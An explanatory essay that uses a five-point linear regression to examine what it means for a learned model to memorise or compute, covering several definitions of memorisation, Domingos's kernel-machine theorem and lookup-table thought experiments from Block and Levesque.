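# How to tell memorisation from computation in learned models, with linear regression as the worked case

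## What it means to recall an example or calculate a function

Machine learning means fitting a function to examples. A programmer collects inputs with their correct outputs, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs come close to those examples, and people then use the function on new inputs. A function can match its examples by memorisation or by computation. Memorisation means answering with information specific to individual training examples, the way a child who knows the times tables by heart answers 7 × 8. Computation means answering with a procedure that applies to many inputs, including inputs never seen in training, as long multiplication does. We can't tell from a correct answer alone which of the two produced it, and for large neural networks, the functions behind today's language models, it is hard to tell even after inspecting every number inside. Linear regression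 is an easier place to start because anyone can work through it by hand.

### Four models of five points

The points (1,2), (2,4), (3,5), (4,4) and (5,5) are training examples. Each pairs an input x with its known output y, called the label. Four models of these points behave very differently at x = 6, which is not one of the training inputs.

A lookup table stores an output for each input in a list. It has no entry for x = 6, so it returns no output. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest stored input, x = 5, and gives 5. The straight line y = 2.2 + 0.6x gives 5.8, and a fourth-degree polynomial through all five points gives 17.

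| Model | Output at x = 3 (label 5) | Output at x = 6 | Sum of squared errors on the five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 5 | none | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Least-squares line | 4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 17 | 0 |

The line's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts, are its intercept, 2.2, and its slope, 0.6. A residual is a label minus the model's output for that input; the line's residuals are −0.8, 0.6, 1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 2.4, the smallest sum possible for a straight line. "Least squares" means choosing the parameters that minimise this sum.

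A little algebra gives the two numbers directly. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also finds them. It starts from any values and repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With intercept and slope both at zero, the sum of squares is 86. One step of size 0.01 moves the intercept to 0.4 and the slope to 1.32, which reduces the sum to about 8.2. With further steps, they settle at 2.2 and 0.6. A common variant of linear regression, ridge regression, adds a penalty on large coefficients. If the penalty is twice the square of the slope, the best slope drops to 0.5 and the prediction at 6 drops to 5.5.

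Now the polynomial. Written out, it is

y = 5 − (35/4)x + (187/24)x² − (9/4)x³ + (5/24)x⁴,

and it is a linear regression as well. "Linear" refers to the way the coefficients enter the formula, and here they simply multiply the features 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ before everything is added up. The same least-squares criterion chooses them. With five coefficients for five points it can bring the sum of squares to zero, which is called interpolation: fitting every training label exactly, noise included. So somebody who knows only that a model is "a linear regression" doesn't know whether it smooths its labels or returns them all intact.

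Adding x⁵ as a feature gives the model six coefficients for five examples. It is then overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. We can add c times (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4)(x−5) to the polynomial above, for any number c, and still fit the five points perfectly, because the product is zero at each of them. At x = 6 the product is 120, so the prediction becomes 17 + 120c, which can be any number. For example, c = −0.1 gives 5, the nearest neighbour's answer. The labels alone no longer determine the prediction, which now also depends on some other part of the fitting, such as a ridge penalty or the path that gradient descent takes.

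Training error is a model's average error on the examples used to fit it. Here, the average squared error is 0.48 for the line and zero for the other three models. Test error is the average error on examples kept out of the fitting. Suppose a sixth observation is (6,6). The squared error there is 0.04 for the line, 1 for the nearest neighbour and 121 for the polynomial. But the five points don't rule out a label of 17, which is what the polynomial predicts, and if the labels did follow the polynomial, the line's prediction would be far off.

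The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), calculates the error of an interpolating model when labels are noisy. Suppose each label is a true value plus independent noise of variance σ². At a training input, the model returns the true value plus the old noise, while a fresh label is the true value plus new noise. The expected squared error is therefore 2σ², twice that of predicting with the true function. A line fitted to five points has an expected squared error of 1.4σ² on average at those inputs, provided the true function is a straight line. Shalizi points out that the error is 2σ² for every interpolating model, so errors at the training inputs can't be used to tell a good one from a bad one. The nearest-neighbour model and the polynomial give different predictions only at other inputs, such as x =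 6.

A neural network is also a fitted function, with more parameters and a more flexible shape. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a standard kind. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix A and adds a vector b. Every layer but the last then replaces negative results with zero. The parameters are the entries of the matrices and vectors. Without the zeroing step, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. Zeroing lets even small networks interpolate. Yang and Yang cite a result that two layers and 2N + d parameters are enough to fit any labels on N examples of d numbers each, which is 11 parameters for the five points. A language model is a more elaborate network that outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

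### Five meanings of "memorised"

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that definitions of memorization were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and that many papers used the word simply to mean learning or fitting. At least five meanings are worth distinguishing.

One is *reproduction*, where the model returns the training label. Theorists who study what networks can fit mean this. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024), for example, calls a network a memorisation of a dataset if it outputs the right label for every example in it. The polynomial passes this test, returning 2, 4, 5, 4 and 5. The line returns 2.8, 3.4, 4, 4.6 and 5.2, and misses every label. Yet reproduction is weak evidence about how a model works. If the five labels had been 2.8, 3.4, 4, 4.6 and 5.2, the line would have reproduced them all, using two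 coefficients and storing nothing about any particular point. Wei and colleagues make a similar complaint about "exact memorization", which counts how often a language model's top prediction is the correct next token, because this is the same as measuring accuracy.

*Dependence* is a causal notion. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks how much a labelled example affects the model's prediction on that same input, which can be tested by training with and without the example. If the model predicts the label correctly either way, memorising it was unnecessary. If the label was set by a coin flip, no algorithm can predict it better than chance without having seen it, so a model that fits it must have memorised it. Dependence comes in degrees, and the line has some because its predictions are weighted sums of the five labels, so changing one label shifts the line.

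*Storage* is the presence of information about the example in the parameters. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) discusses one measure of it, the mutual information between model and dataset, which is roughly how much can be learned about the training data from the model. Anyone who knows the inputs can recover all five labels from the polynomial's five coefficients, but not from the line's two, since many sets of labels give the same line. A model can also answer correctly without storage. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains the problem 2¹⁰⁰ and its 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic may produce those digits without storing anything about that text.

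Storage is hard to observe in networks. In the law-review article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress that a language model's parameters encode information about its training data, but not in separate entries as a database would. They add that even the models' developers typically cannot locate a particular piece of that information. Courts have had to decide whether such an encoding is a copy. A German court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images.

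*Extraction* means recovering training data from a model by giving it inputs. Lemley and Cooper treat memorisation as a property of the model and extraction as something observable in its outputs. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may encode a text that no prompt reliably gets it to output. It may also output a training text for reasons unrelated to having trained on it. For example, a capable model told to repeat a passage in the prompt can do so equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data. A claim of extraction therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model never saw in training.

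The strictest meaning of recall is *pure lookup*, where the model only returns what it has stored. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists a version for models that generate text, "perfect memorization", in which generating amounts to picking a training example at random. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) builds a lookup table for adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. The table stores the answers to 3,830 pairs of numbers and outputs zeros for the other 8,939. With a fixed rule for breaking the resulting ties, it gets between 0.76% and 0.91% of the unseen pairs right, about the 1 in 113 expected from random guessing.

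A neural network can also do lookup, as Yang and Yang's proof shows. Their network first maps each input to a single number. It then attaches two large integers, one made by joining the binary digits of a block of stored inputs, the other by joining those of their labels. The remaining layers unpack the integers, compare the stored inputs with the current one, and output the matching input's label. If we treat the five points as one block and skip the rescaling that the proof needs, the inputs become the integer 5349 and the labels become 10597. Such a network also outputs a number at x = 6, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about that number.

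The length of a model's description gives a rough way to tell lookup from a rule. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) compares a nearest-neighbour model, whose description grows in proportion to the number of examples, with a linear classifier, whose description stays the same length when the number of dimensions is fixed. By that standard an interpolating polynomial counts as lookup, since n points generally need n coefficients. But the difference in length depends on the data having a pattern to exploit. The same paper finds that for some simple graphs whose connections a model has to memorise, a lookup table and a more structured alternative need nearly the same number of bits.

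The polynomial both memorises and computes. It reproduces every label and, like the table, stores enough to recover them all. But 17, its output for the input 6, is not the label of any training example. It comes from arithmetic that works equally well on 7 (where it gives 54) or 2.5, so the polynomial computes, whether or not the result is a good prediction. Nearest neighbour is mixed in the opposite way, since its procedure covers every input but its output is always a stored label. A model can therefore memorise in one sense and compute in another, so we can't say whether it has memorised without specifying which sense we mean.

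"Computes" also needs care, because different procedures can compute the same function. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, describes Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor in two ways, by repeated subtraction and by taking remainders. Both give the same outputs. Every program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, but the converse is false because there are other ways to find a remainder. Likewise, the table, the nearest neighbour and the polynomial use different procedures but give the same outputs on the five training inputs.

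### Why memorisation is not overfitting

Overfitting is following the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. Its usual measure is the generalisation gap, test error minus training error, and some researchers have defined memorisation as that gap. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) reject this definition in their survey, *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*. The gap is an average, so it cannot identify which examples a model has memorised. Memorisation also usually begins before overfitting does, and memorising particular examples can improve performance on new data, whereas overfitting harms it.

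Rare cases help explain that last claim. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that fitted penguins into its general pattern for birds might distort the pattern, whereas one that stores them as an exception keeps the pattern intact and may do better on the next penguin. The essay also describes "benign overfitting", in which a model fits the quirks of individual examples but this distorts its predictions only near those examples.

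Van den Burg and Williams (2021) argue in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* that overfitting is a global property of a model, while memorisation can be confined to one region of the data. They compare two ways of estimating how data are distributed. Fitting a normal distribution means estimating its centre and spread from all the observations, so deleting one changes little unless it is an outlier. A kernel density estimate adds up small bumps, one centred on each observation, so in a sparse region the estimate may come from a single bump. Such a model can memorise an isolated observation and still generalise well elsewhere. In their experiments with image-generating networks, memorisation could appear early in training, so training for too long was not the cause.

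*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) concludes that overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary, because language models memorise text even when their developers have removed most of the duplicates from the training data. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported. But if memorising means reproducing, the five points are a counterexample to the claim that it is sufficient. The least-squares cubic has a training error of 0.07, against the line's 0.48, and predicts 8 at x = 6. If the new observation there is again (6,6), the cubic's squared error is 4 and the line's is 0.04. The cubic overfits, yet it reproduces none of its five training labels.

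## The same prediction written as a formula and as a sum over examples

We can get the least-squares line's prediction of 5.8 at x = 6 by putting 6 into the formula 2.2 + 0.6x, or by multiplying each of the five training labels by a weight and adding the results. The two methods agree at every input. The formula looks like computation, while the weighted sum looks like recall because every training label appears in it. Several researchers have concluded from the weighted sum that linear regression, or even deep learning as a whole, is a form of memory.

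### Deriving the two forms

Call the intercept a and the slope b. At the least-squares solution, the derivatives of the sum of squared errors with respect to a and b are both zero. This gives two equations, where n is the number of training examples and Σ means a sum over them:

na + bΣx = Σy

aΣx + bΣx² = Σxy

For the five points, n = 5, Σx = 15, Σx² = 55, Σy = 20 and Σxy = 66. The equations are then 5a + 15b = 20 and 15a + 55b = 66, which give a = 2.2 and b = 0.6.

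Matrix notation extends this to any number of features. Let X be a table with one row per example, here (1, xᵢ), where the 1 goes with the intercept. Let y be the column of labels and X′ be X with its rows and columns swapped. The coefficients are (X′X)⁻¹X′y, and the prediction for a new input x, here (1, 6), is

x′(X′X)⁻¹X′y.

We can carry out these multiplications in either order. If we start from the right, we combine the labels with the training inputs, get the coefficients 2.2 and 0.6, and bring in the new input last. If we start from the left, we combine the new input with the training inputs, get one number for each example, and bring in the labels last:

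prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = x′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ.

The number wᵢ is the example weight. In the five-point example, (X′X)⁻¹ has the rows (1.1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.1). Multiplying by (1, 6) gives (−0.7, 0.3), so an example with input xᵢ has the weight −0.7 + 0.3xᵢ. The five weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the prediction is

(−0.4 × 2) + (−0.1 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.8 × 5) = 5.8.

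The weights depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so they have a simple causal meaning. If the label at x = 5 had been 6 instead of 5, the prediction would have been 0.8 higher. If the label at x = 1 had been 3 instead of 2, the prediction would have been 0.4 lower. (An example's weight in the prediction at its own input is its leverage.)

### How the weights differ from ordinary similarity

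The usual way to recall by similarity is to average the stored labels, giving more weight to closer examples. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) describes a standard version, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It gives each example a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the example's distance from the new input and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off, then divides each weight by the total so that they add up to one. The table compares this estimator, with σ = 1, with the least-squares line and the fourth-degree polynomial that passes through all five points.

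| Training example | Nadaraya–Watson weight at x = 6 | Line's weight at x = 6 | Line's weight at x = 10 | Polynomial's weight at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.00 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 0.00 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| (3, 5) | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −10 |
| (5, 5) | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Prediction | 4.82 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 17 |

Because the Nadaraya–Watson weights are positive and add up to one, the prediction always lies between the lowest and highest labels. The line's weights also add up to one, but some are negative, so its prediction can be 5.8 even though no label is higher than 5. These weights also grow in magnitude as the new input moves away from the data. At x = 100 they range from −19.2 to 19.6, whereas a similarity-based average would give the label of the nearest example.

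The line's weights are odd even inside the range of the data. At x = 3 they are all 0.2, so the stored example (3, 5) counts no more than the other four, and the prediction is the mean label, 4. At x = 4 the example at x = 5 has a weight of 0.4, while the example at x = 4 has only 0.3. A system that looked up stored cases by similarity would be unlikely to give more weight to a neighbour than to an exact match. At any training input, the polynomial instead puts a weight of 1 on that example and 0 on the rest, so its prediction is exactly the stored label.

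In *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, Goulet Coulombe (2025) still treats the line's weights as similarities, but between transformed inputs. The transformation puts the features on a common scale and removes the correlations between them. The weight is then the inner product of two transformed inputs, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the five points, one suitable transformation replaces x with the pair (1/√5, (x − 3)/√10). The input 6 becomes about (0.45, 0.95) and the input 1 becomes about (0.45, −0.63). Their inner product is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is negative because the two inputs are far from the mean on opposite sides. Goulet Coulombe points out that no nearest-neighbour rule can give an example a negative weight.

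### Regression as a memory

Goulet Coulombe uses this result to connect least squares with attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Attention takes the inner product of a vector called the query with each of a list of vectors called keys, turns these inner products into weights, and computes a weighted sum of a list of values. For least squares, the query is the new input, the keys are the training inputs and the values are their labels. If the inner products use the matrix (X′X)⁻¹ and we leave out softmax, the step that makes all the weights positive, the output is exactly the least-squares prediction.

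The proof is correct, but we can learn little from it about whether a regression recalls its examples. Goulet Coulombe describes the identity as "a purely algebraic reorganization that holds for any dataset", so it holds whether the labels are random or follow a rule, and whether the line is fitted to two points or a million.

He also shows that the weights are not unique for a given set of labels. For the five-point line, the weights (2.2 + 0.6x)(20 + 66xᵢ)/4756 also give the line's prediction at every input. At x = 6 they are about 0.105, 0.185, 0.266, 0.346 and 0.427, all positive, and they again produce 5.8. So we can write the same line, fitted to the same labels, as a sum with negative weights or without them. The weights x′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ give the least-squares prediction for every possible set of labels, whereas the alternative weights give it only when Σy and Σxy are in the ratio 20 to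 66, as they are for our labels. Changing any one of the five labels breaks this ratio, so the alternative weights don't tell us how the prediction would respond.

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, treat associative memory as a regression problem. An associative memory stores key-value pairs and returns something close to the value when given the key. Their example is a friend's name bringing the friend to mind. Building such a memory means finding a function whose output at each key is close to the stored value, which is regression. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1972. The classic associative memories used only linear maps, so they are linear regressions.

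By this definition, our line is an associative memory for five pairs, though not a good one, since it returns 4 for the key 3 instead of the stored 5. Wang and colleagues call a memory perfect if it returns every value exactly, as the polynomial does. A straight line can be perfect for any two points with different inputs, but it fits a third exactly only if that point happens to lie on the line. Any function that comes near its training labels counts as a memory here, so calling a regression an associative memory means only that it fits its data. Wei and colleagues complained about this loose usage in their survey of memorisation.

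One of their derivations shows how much of the computation can't be assigned to individual pairs. Linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute, is least squares with the matrix (X′X)⁻¹ left out. Its output is a sum of labels weighted by raw inner products between the new input and the stored ones. For the five points at x = 6, this gives 20 + 66 × 6 = 416. Getting from 416 to the least-squares prediction of 5.8 requires (X′X)⁻¹, which is computed from all the inputs together.

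Gradient descent gives another version of the memory reading. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, consider a linear layer, the part of a network that multiplies its input by a matrix. Each training example changes the matrix by the product of an input and an error signal, so the final matrix is the starting matrix plus a sum of such products. Instead of adding up the products, we could keep the whole list of inputs and error signals, compare each new input with every entry, and get identical outputs. Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in the list form, and that the only limit is how well retrieval works. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) concludes that linear layers "effectively memorize their experienced error patterns".

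We can check this on the first step of gradient descent for the five points, which moved the line from zero to 0.4 + 1.32x. The new line predicts 8.32 at x = 6. Before the step, the error on each example was its whole label, so in the list form each example contributes 0.02yᵢ(1 + 6xᵢ) to the prediction, where 0.02 is twice the step size. The contributions add up to the same number, 0.28 + 1.04 + 1.9 + 2.0 + 3.1 = 8.32.

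Suppose training continues after the line has settled at 2.2 + 0.6x. The line still misses every label, so the errors on the individual examples don't vanish, and another thousand steps would add −16, 12, 20, −12 and −4 to the five entries in the list. These additions cancel at every input, so the line doesn't move. The supposed memory can therefore grow without limit while the model stays the same. Irie and colleagues note that the list form is not unique and that a more compact list can replace it. They defend their version because it connects each output with training examples, which helps in interpreting a network. But the list can be useful for tracing an output back to the data without describing what the network stores.

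### Kernels and Domingos's theorem

Other models also have a form that sums over examples, and the general result for them uses kernels. A kernel is a function K(x, z) that scores how alike two inputs are and has the mathematical properties of an inner product. Kernel ridge regression searches a large family of functions for the one that minimises the squared error on the training examples plus a penalty, λ times the squared size of the function. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, use the representer theorem, which states that the best function always has the form

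f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ),

with one coefficient αᵢ for each training example. The reason is short. We can split any function in the family into a combination of the functions K(x, xᵢ) and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it doesn't improve the fit, but it does add to the penalty. The best function therefore has no remainder.

The theorem describes the form of the best function, regardless of how anyone finds or stores it. With the kernel K(x, z) = 1 + xz, the sum becomes Σαᵢ + xΣαᵢxᵢ, which is a straight line with two coefficients. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − z)²/2σ²), each example contributes a bump centred on its input, and the bumps generally don't combine into a formula of fixed length.

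Neural networks don't minimise a penalty of this kind, so the representer theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Domingos (2020) derives a similar form from the training process in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A model's gradient at an input lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients, which is large if the same parameter changes move both outputs. A network's gradients change as it learns, so Domingos adds up the tangent kernel over all of training and calls the result the path kernel.

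The proof has four steps, and it assumes that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps:

1. The output at x changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parameters, of the gradient entry for that parameter times the parameter's own rate of change.
2. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to minus the derivative of the total loss.
3. The total loss is a sum over training examples, so its derivative is too. Each example contributes its own error signal times its own gradient.
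4. Reordering the sums gives the rate of change at x as a sum over examples of minus the error signal times the tangent kernel K(x, xᵢ).

Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b,

where K is now the path kernel, b is the output of the untrained model, and aᵢ is an average of minus the error signal on example i during training. For the line, the gradient at x is (1, x), so the tangent kernel is 1 + x·xᵢ throughout training.

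Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". In his view, a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, each represented by its gradient. He thinks this explains why networks sometimes reproduce whole training examples and why they often fail on inputs far from the training data. He also thinks it casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations.

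### Objections to the theorem's interpretation

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of a kernel machine, which requires that the coefficients aᵢ don't depend on the input x and that b is constant. In Domingos's theorem, both can vary with x. He concedes this in a remark after the proof, but maintains that the coefficients play a similar role to those of ordinary kernel machines. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) objects that functions of this kind can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine.

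The objection is serious because coefficients that vary with the input can reproduce any function. Take any function f and any kernel K that is never zero. Set a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) and all the other coefficients to zero. This writes f as a "sum over examples" that refers to a single example, whatever f does and however it came about. Domingos's coefficients are more constrained, since they are averages of real training errors, so the theorem does have content. But much of the model's behaviour can still come from how those averages vary with x. In linear regression with two parameters, the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training, so the coefficients don't depend on x and the difficulty disappears.

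Bell and colleagues found that training with the step sizes used in practice doesn't follow the smooth path closely, which causes substantial errors in the earlier kernel formulas. They derive an exact version for real steps, provided that the model starts with the same output for every input. This version is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, and it reduces to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend Domingos's formula to optimisers in common use today, including Adam. Their result describes the expected output over random choices of training batches, with an error proportional to the step size, and it assumes smooth networks, which excludes those that use ReLU. They support a memory reading, in which training stores information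 in the network's gradient features and prediction retrieves it. Together these papers largely answer the complaint that the theorem is only approximate, but they don't show that a model with this form recalls its examples.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) address that question more directly in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*. They trained a network to fill in a shape given its outline. It was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in training but failed on shapes that were too different, as Domingos would expect. They then simplified the task to a single row of 128 pixels, some of them marked as borders. A pixel's correct output is 1 if the number of border marks up to that pixel is odd, and 0 otherwise. They designed a network whose structure could carry out this rule and trained it on 10,000 rows with ten marks each, out of roughly 10¹⁴ possible rows. The larger versions learned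 the rule, with an error of about 10⁻⁷ on 100,000 rows with twenty marks each.

Smaller versions of the network found the solution only if they started close to it, and a slight change to the design stopped the network from learning the task at any size. But one success is enough to show that gradient descent can produce a network that applies a rule well outside its training data. Domingos's derivation doesn't depend on any property that distinguishes this case from the failure on filled shapes, so a sum over examples can describe both a model that has found the general rule and one that hasn't.

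A prediction written as a sum over examples can still be accurate far from the data, as the fitted line can be if the true relationship is a straight line. The expectation that predictions get worse with distance comes from kernels such as the Gaussian, which shrink as two inputs move apart, whereas the line's kernel, 1 + x·xᵢ, grows.

### The same equivalence in the psychology of learning

Psychologists had a similar dispute about how people learn functions. In function-learning experiments, people see pairs of quantities and then predict one from the other, sometimes outside the range they have seen. Rule-based theories hold that people estimate an explicit function, such as a straight line, while similarity-based theories hold that people associate each input with its output and respond to a new input according to how close it is to the old ones. *Modeling human function learning with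 Gaussian processes* (Griffiths, Lucas, Williams and Kalish, 2008) showed that a single statistical model can express both kinds of theory.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel determines how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. Given noisy examples, its best prediction is the kernel ridge formula with the noise variance in place of λ. With the kernel for straight lines, we get exactly the same prediction by treating the intercept and slope as uncertain and updating our beliefs about them from the data. The model therefore makes the same predictions whether we describe it as learning a rule or as comparing cases. Other kernels can represent curves or local similarity. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths, Williams and Kalish, 2015) develops the model further.

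Domingos took an equivalence of this kind to mean that apparent rule learning is really memory. The psychologists used theirs to bring two rival theories into one framework. Their conclusion is more cautious, because the equivalence is no more reason to call a line a set of memories than the reverse. Their model also describes which predictions people should make, and leaves open the mental steps they use.

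### What each method has to keep

A prediction can be written as a sum over examples even if the model doesn't recall any of them. For example, the mean of the five labels is 4, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2 on each label, but someone who knows only that the mean is 4 doesn't remember any of the labels.

The line has the same property as the mean. Its two equations use the data only through the five totals n, Σx, Σx², Σy and Σxy, so we could add each point to the totals as it arrives and then delete it. If a sixth point, (6, 6), arrived, the totals would become 6, 21, 91, 26 and 102, and the new line would be about 2.13 + 0.63x, the same line we would get if we had kept all six points. A million points would also need only five totals. If the noise is normally distributed, these totals are what statisticians call sufficient statistics, meaning that once we know them, the individual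 points give no further information about the line's coefficients.

The totals do not determine the individual labels. If the labels had been 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, Σy and Σxy would still be 20 and 66, and the line would be the same. A person who had only the totals could still predict 5.8, but couldn't calculate the weighted sum, because it needs each label separately. We can calculate it because we kept the data, but the model can make the prediction without the data.

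We can even write the line as a weighted sum over points that were never in the training data. If we give the invented points (0, 2.2) and (1, 2.8) the weights 1 − x and x, the weighted sum of their y-values equals the line's prediction at every x. At x = 6, for example, it is (−5 × 2.2) + (6 × 2.8) = 5.8. Being able to write a model as a weighted sum over certain points therefore doesn't show that the model recalls them.

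Unlike linear regression, nearest neighbour generally has to keep every input with its label, since any of them might be the closest to the next input. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel has to keep every training input and a coefficient for each, so what it stores grows with the number of examples. Both methods usually make a prediction by computing the sum over examples. In a special case, though, kernel ridge regression predicts the same as a linear model. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues studied the limit where the number of examples and the number of input features grow in proportion, with features that are independent apart from linear mixing. In that limit, for a large class of kernels, kernel ridge regression gives the same prediction at a random test input as a linear model with suitable ridge penalties, even though the linear model keeps only its coefficients.

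This also creates a difficulty for Domingos's claim that a network's weights store all the examples in superposition. He counts it as an advantage that the storage space doesn't depend on the number of examples, but adding items together in a fixed space generally loses information about each one. The coefficients 2.2 and 0.6 are a superposition of the five examples in his sense, and nobody can recover the labels from them. Large networks may have enough parameters to keep much more information. Whether a particular network does depends on its size, data and training, and the theorem applies either way.

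The example weights in the sum give the exact change in the prediction for a change in any label, and for most inputs, the line's prediction depends on every label. This dependence doesn't show that the model stores the labels or looks anything up.

A model with a short formula may also have memorised its data. The fourth-degree polynomial has a formula with five coefficients, from which we can recover all five labels. We can also fit it from fourteen totals, however many points there are. With five points, that is more numbers than the data contained. With a million points at different inputs, the totals would be a drastic summary, and the polynomial fitted from them could return the individual labels only by coincidence.

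## Thought experiments about lookup tables

The line through the five points can make predictions without storing any of its training examples. Philosophers have considered the opposite extreme, asking how much a machine could do if it stored every answer and worked nothing out. In their thought experiments, memorising means only looking up stored answers.

### Block's conversation machine

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces an objection to the test to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a prepared response to every possible input would pass, although we wouldn't ordinarily call that thinking. The philosopher Ned Block worked out how such a machine could operate in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*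 (1981).

The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is huge but finite, because English has a finite number of words. In the thought experiment, a team of programmers records every string in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

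This machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type within the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation while only one of them was intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He allows that Martians with mental mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent, as long as they weren't searching through recorded strings.

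The obvious objection is that the recording would be too large. Block supposes, admitting that the figure is arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, and that it could be made smaller. For example, the programmers could store shared openings once, in a branching tree, or restrict the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. But he accepts that such savings only delay the point at which the recording becomes too large.

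Other philosophers dispute the conclusion about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But one part of Block's argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is. A complete table gives the same outputs as a working procedure, so no set of questions can tell them apart. This leaves open when a table could be complete.

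### Levesque's books for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque approached this through another thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines answering messages in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by following the instructions in a book. He claims that even if he memorised the book, he still wouldn't know Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on what is in the book, which nobody can specify for Chinese, so he replaces Chinese with addition.

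Levesque imagines a person in a room who can't add. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the sum. The person has Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on, and after the twentieth copies out the answer printed there. Levesque agrees with Searle that this isn't adding, even if the person does it all from memory.

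But Book A can't exist. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, a generous estimate, and each atom would still have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ answers. Leaving out most of the entries doesn't help, because a book covering 10²⁰ lists would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of including a randomly chosen list.

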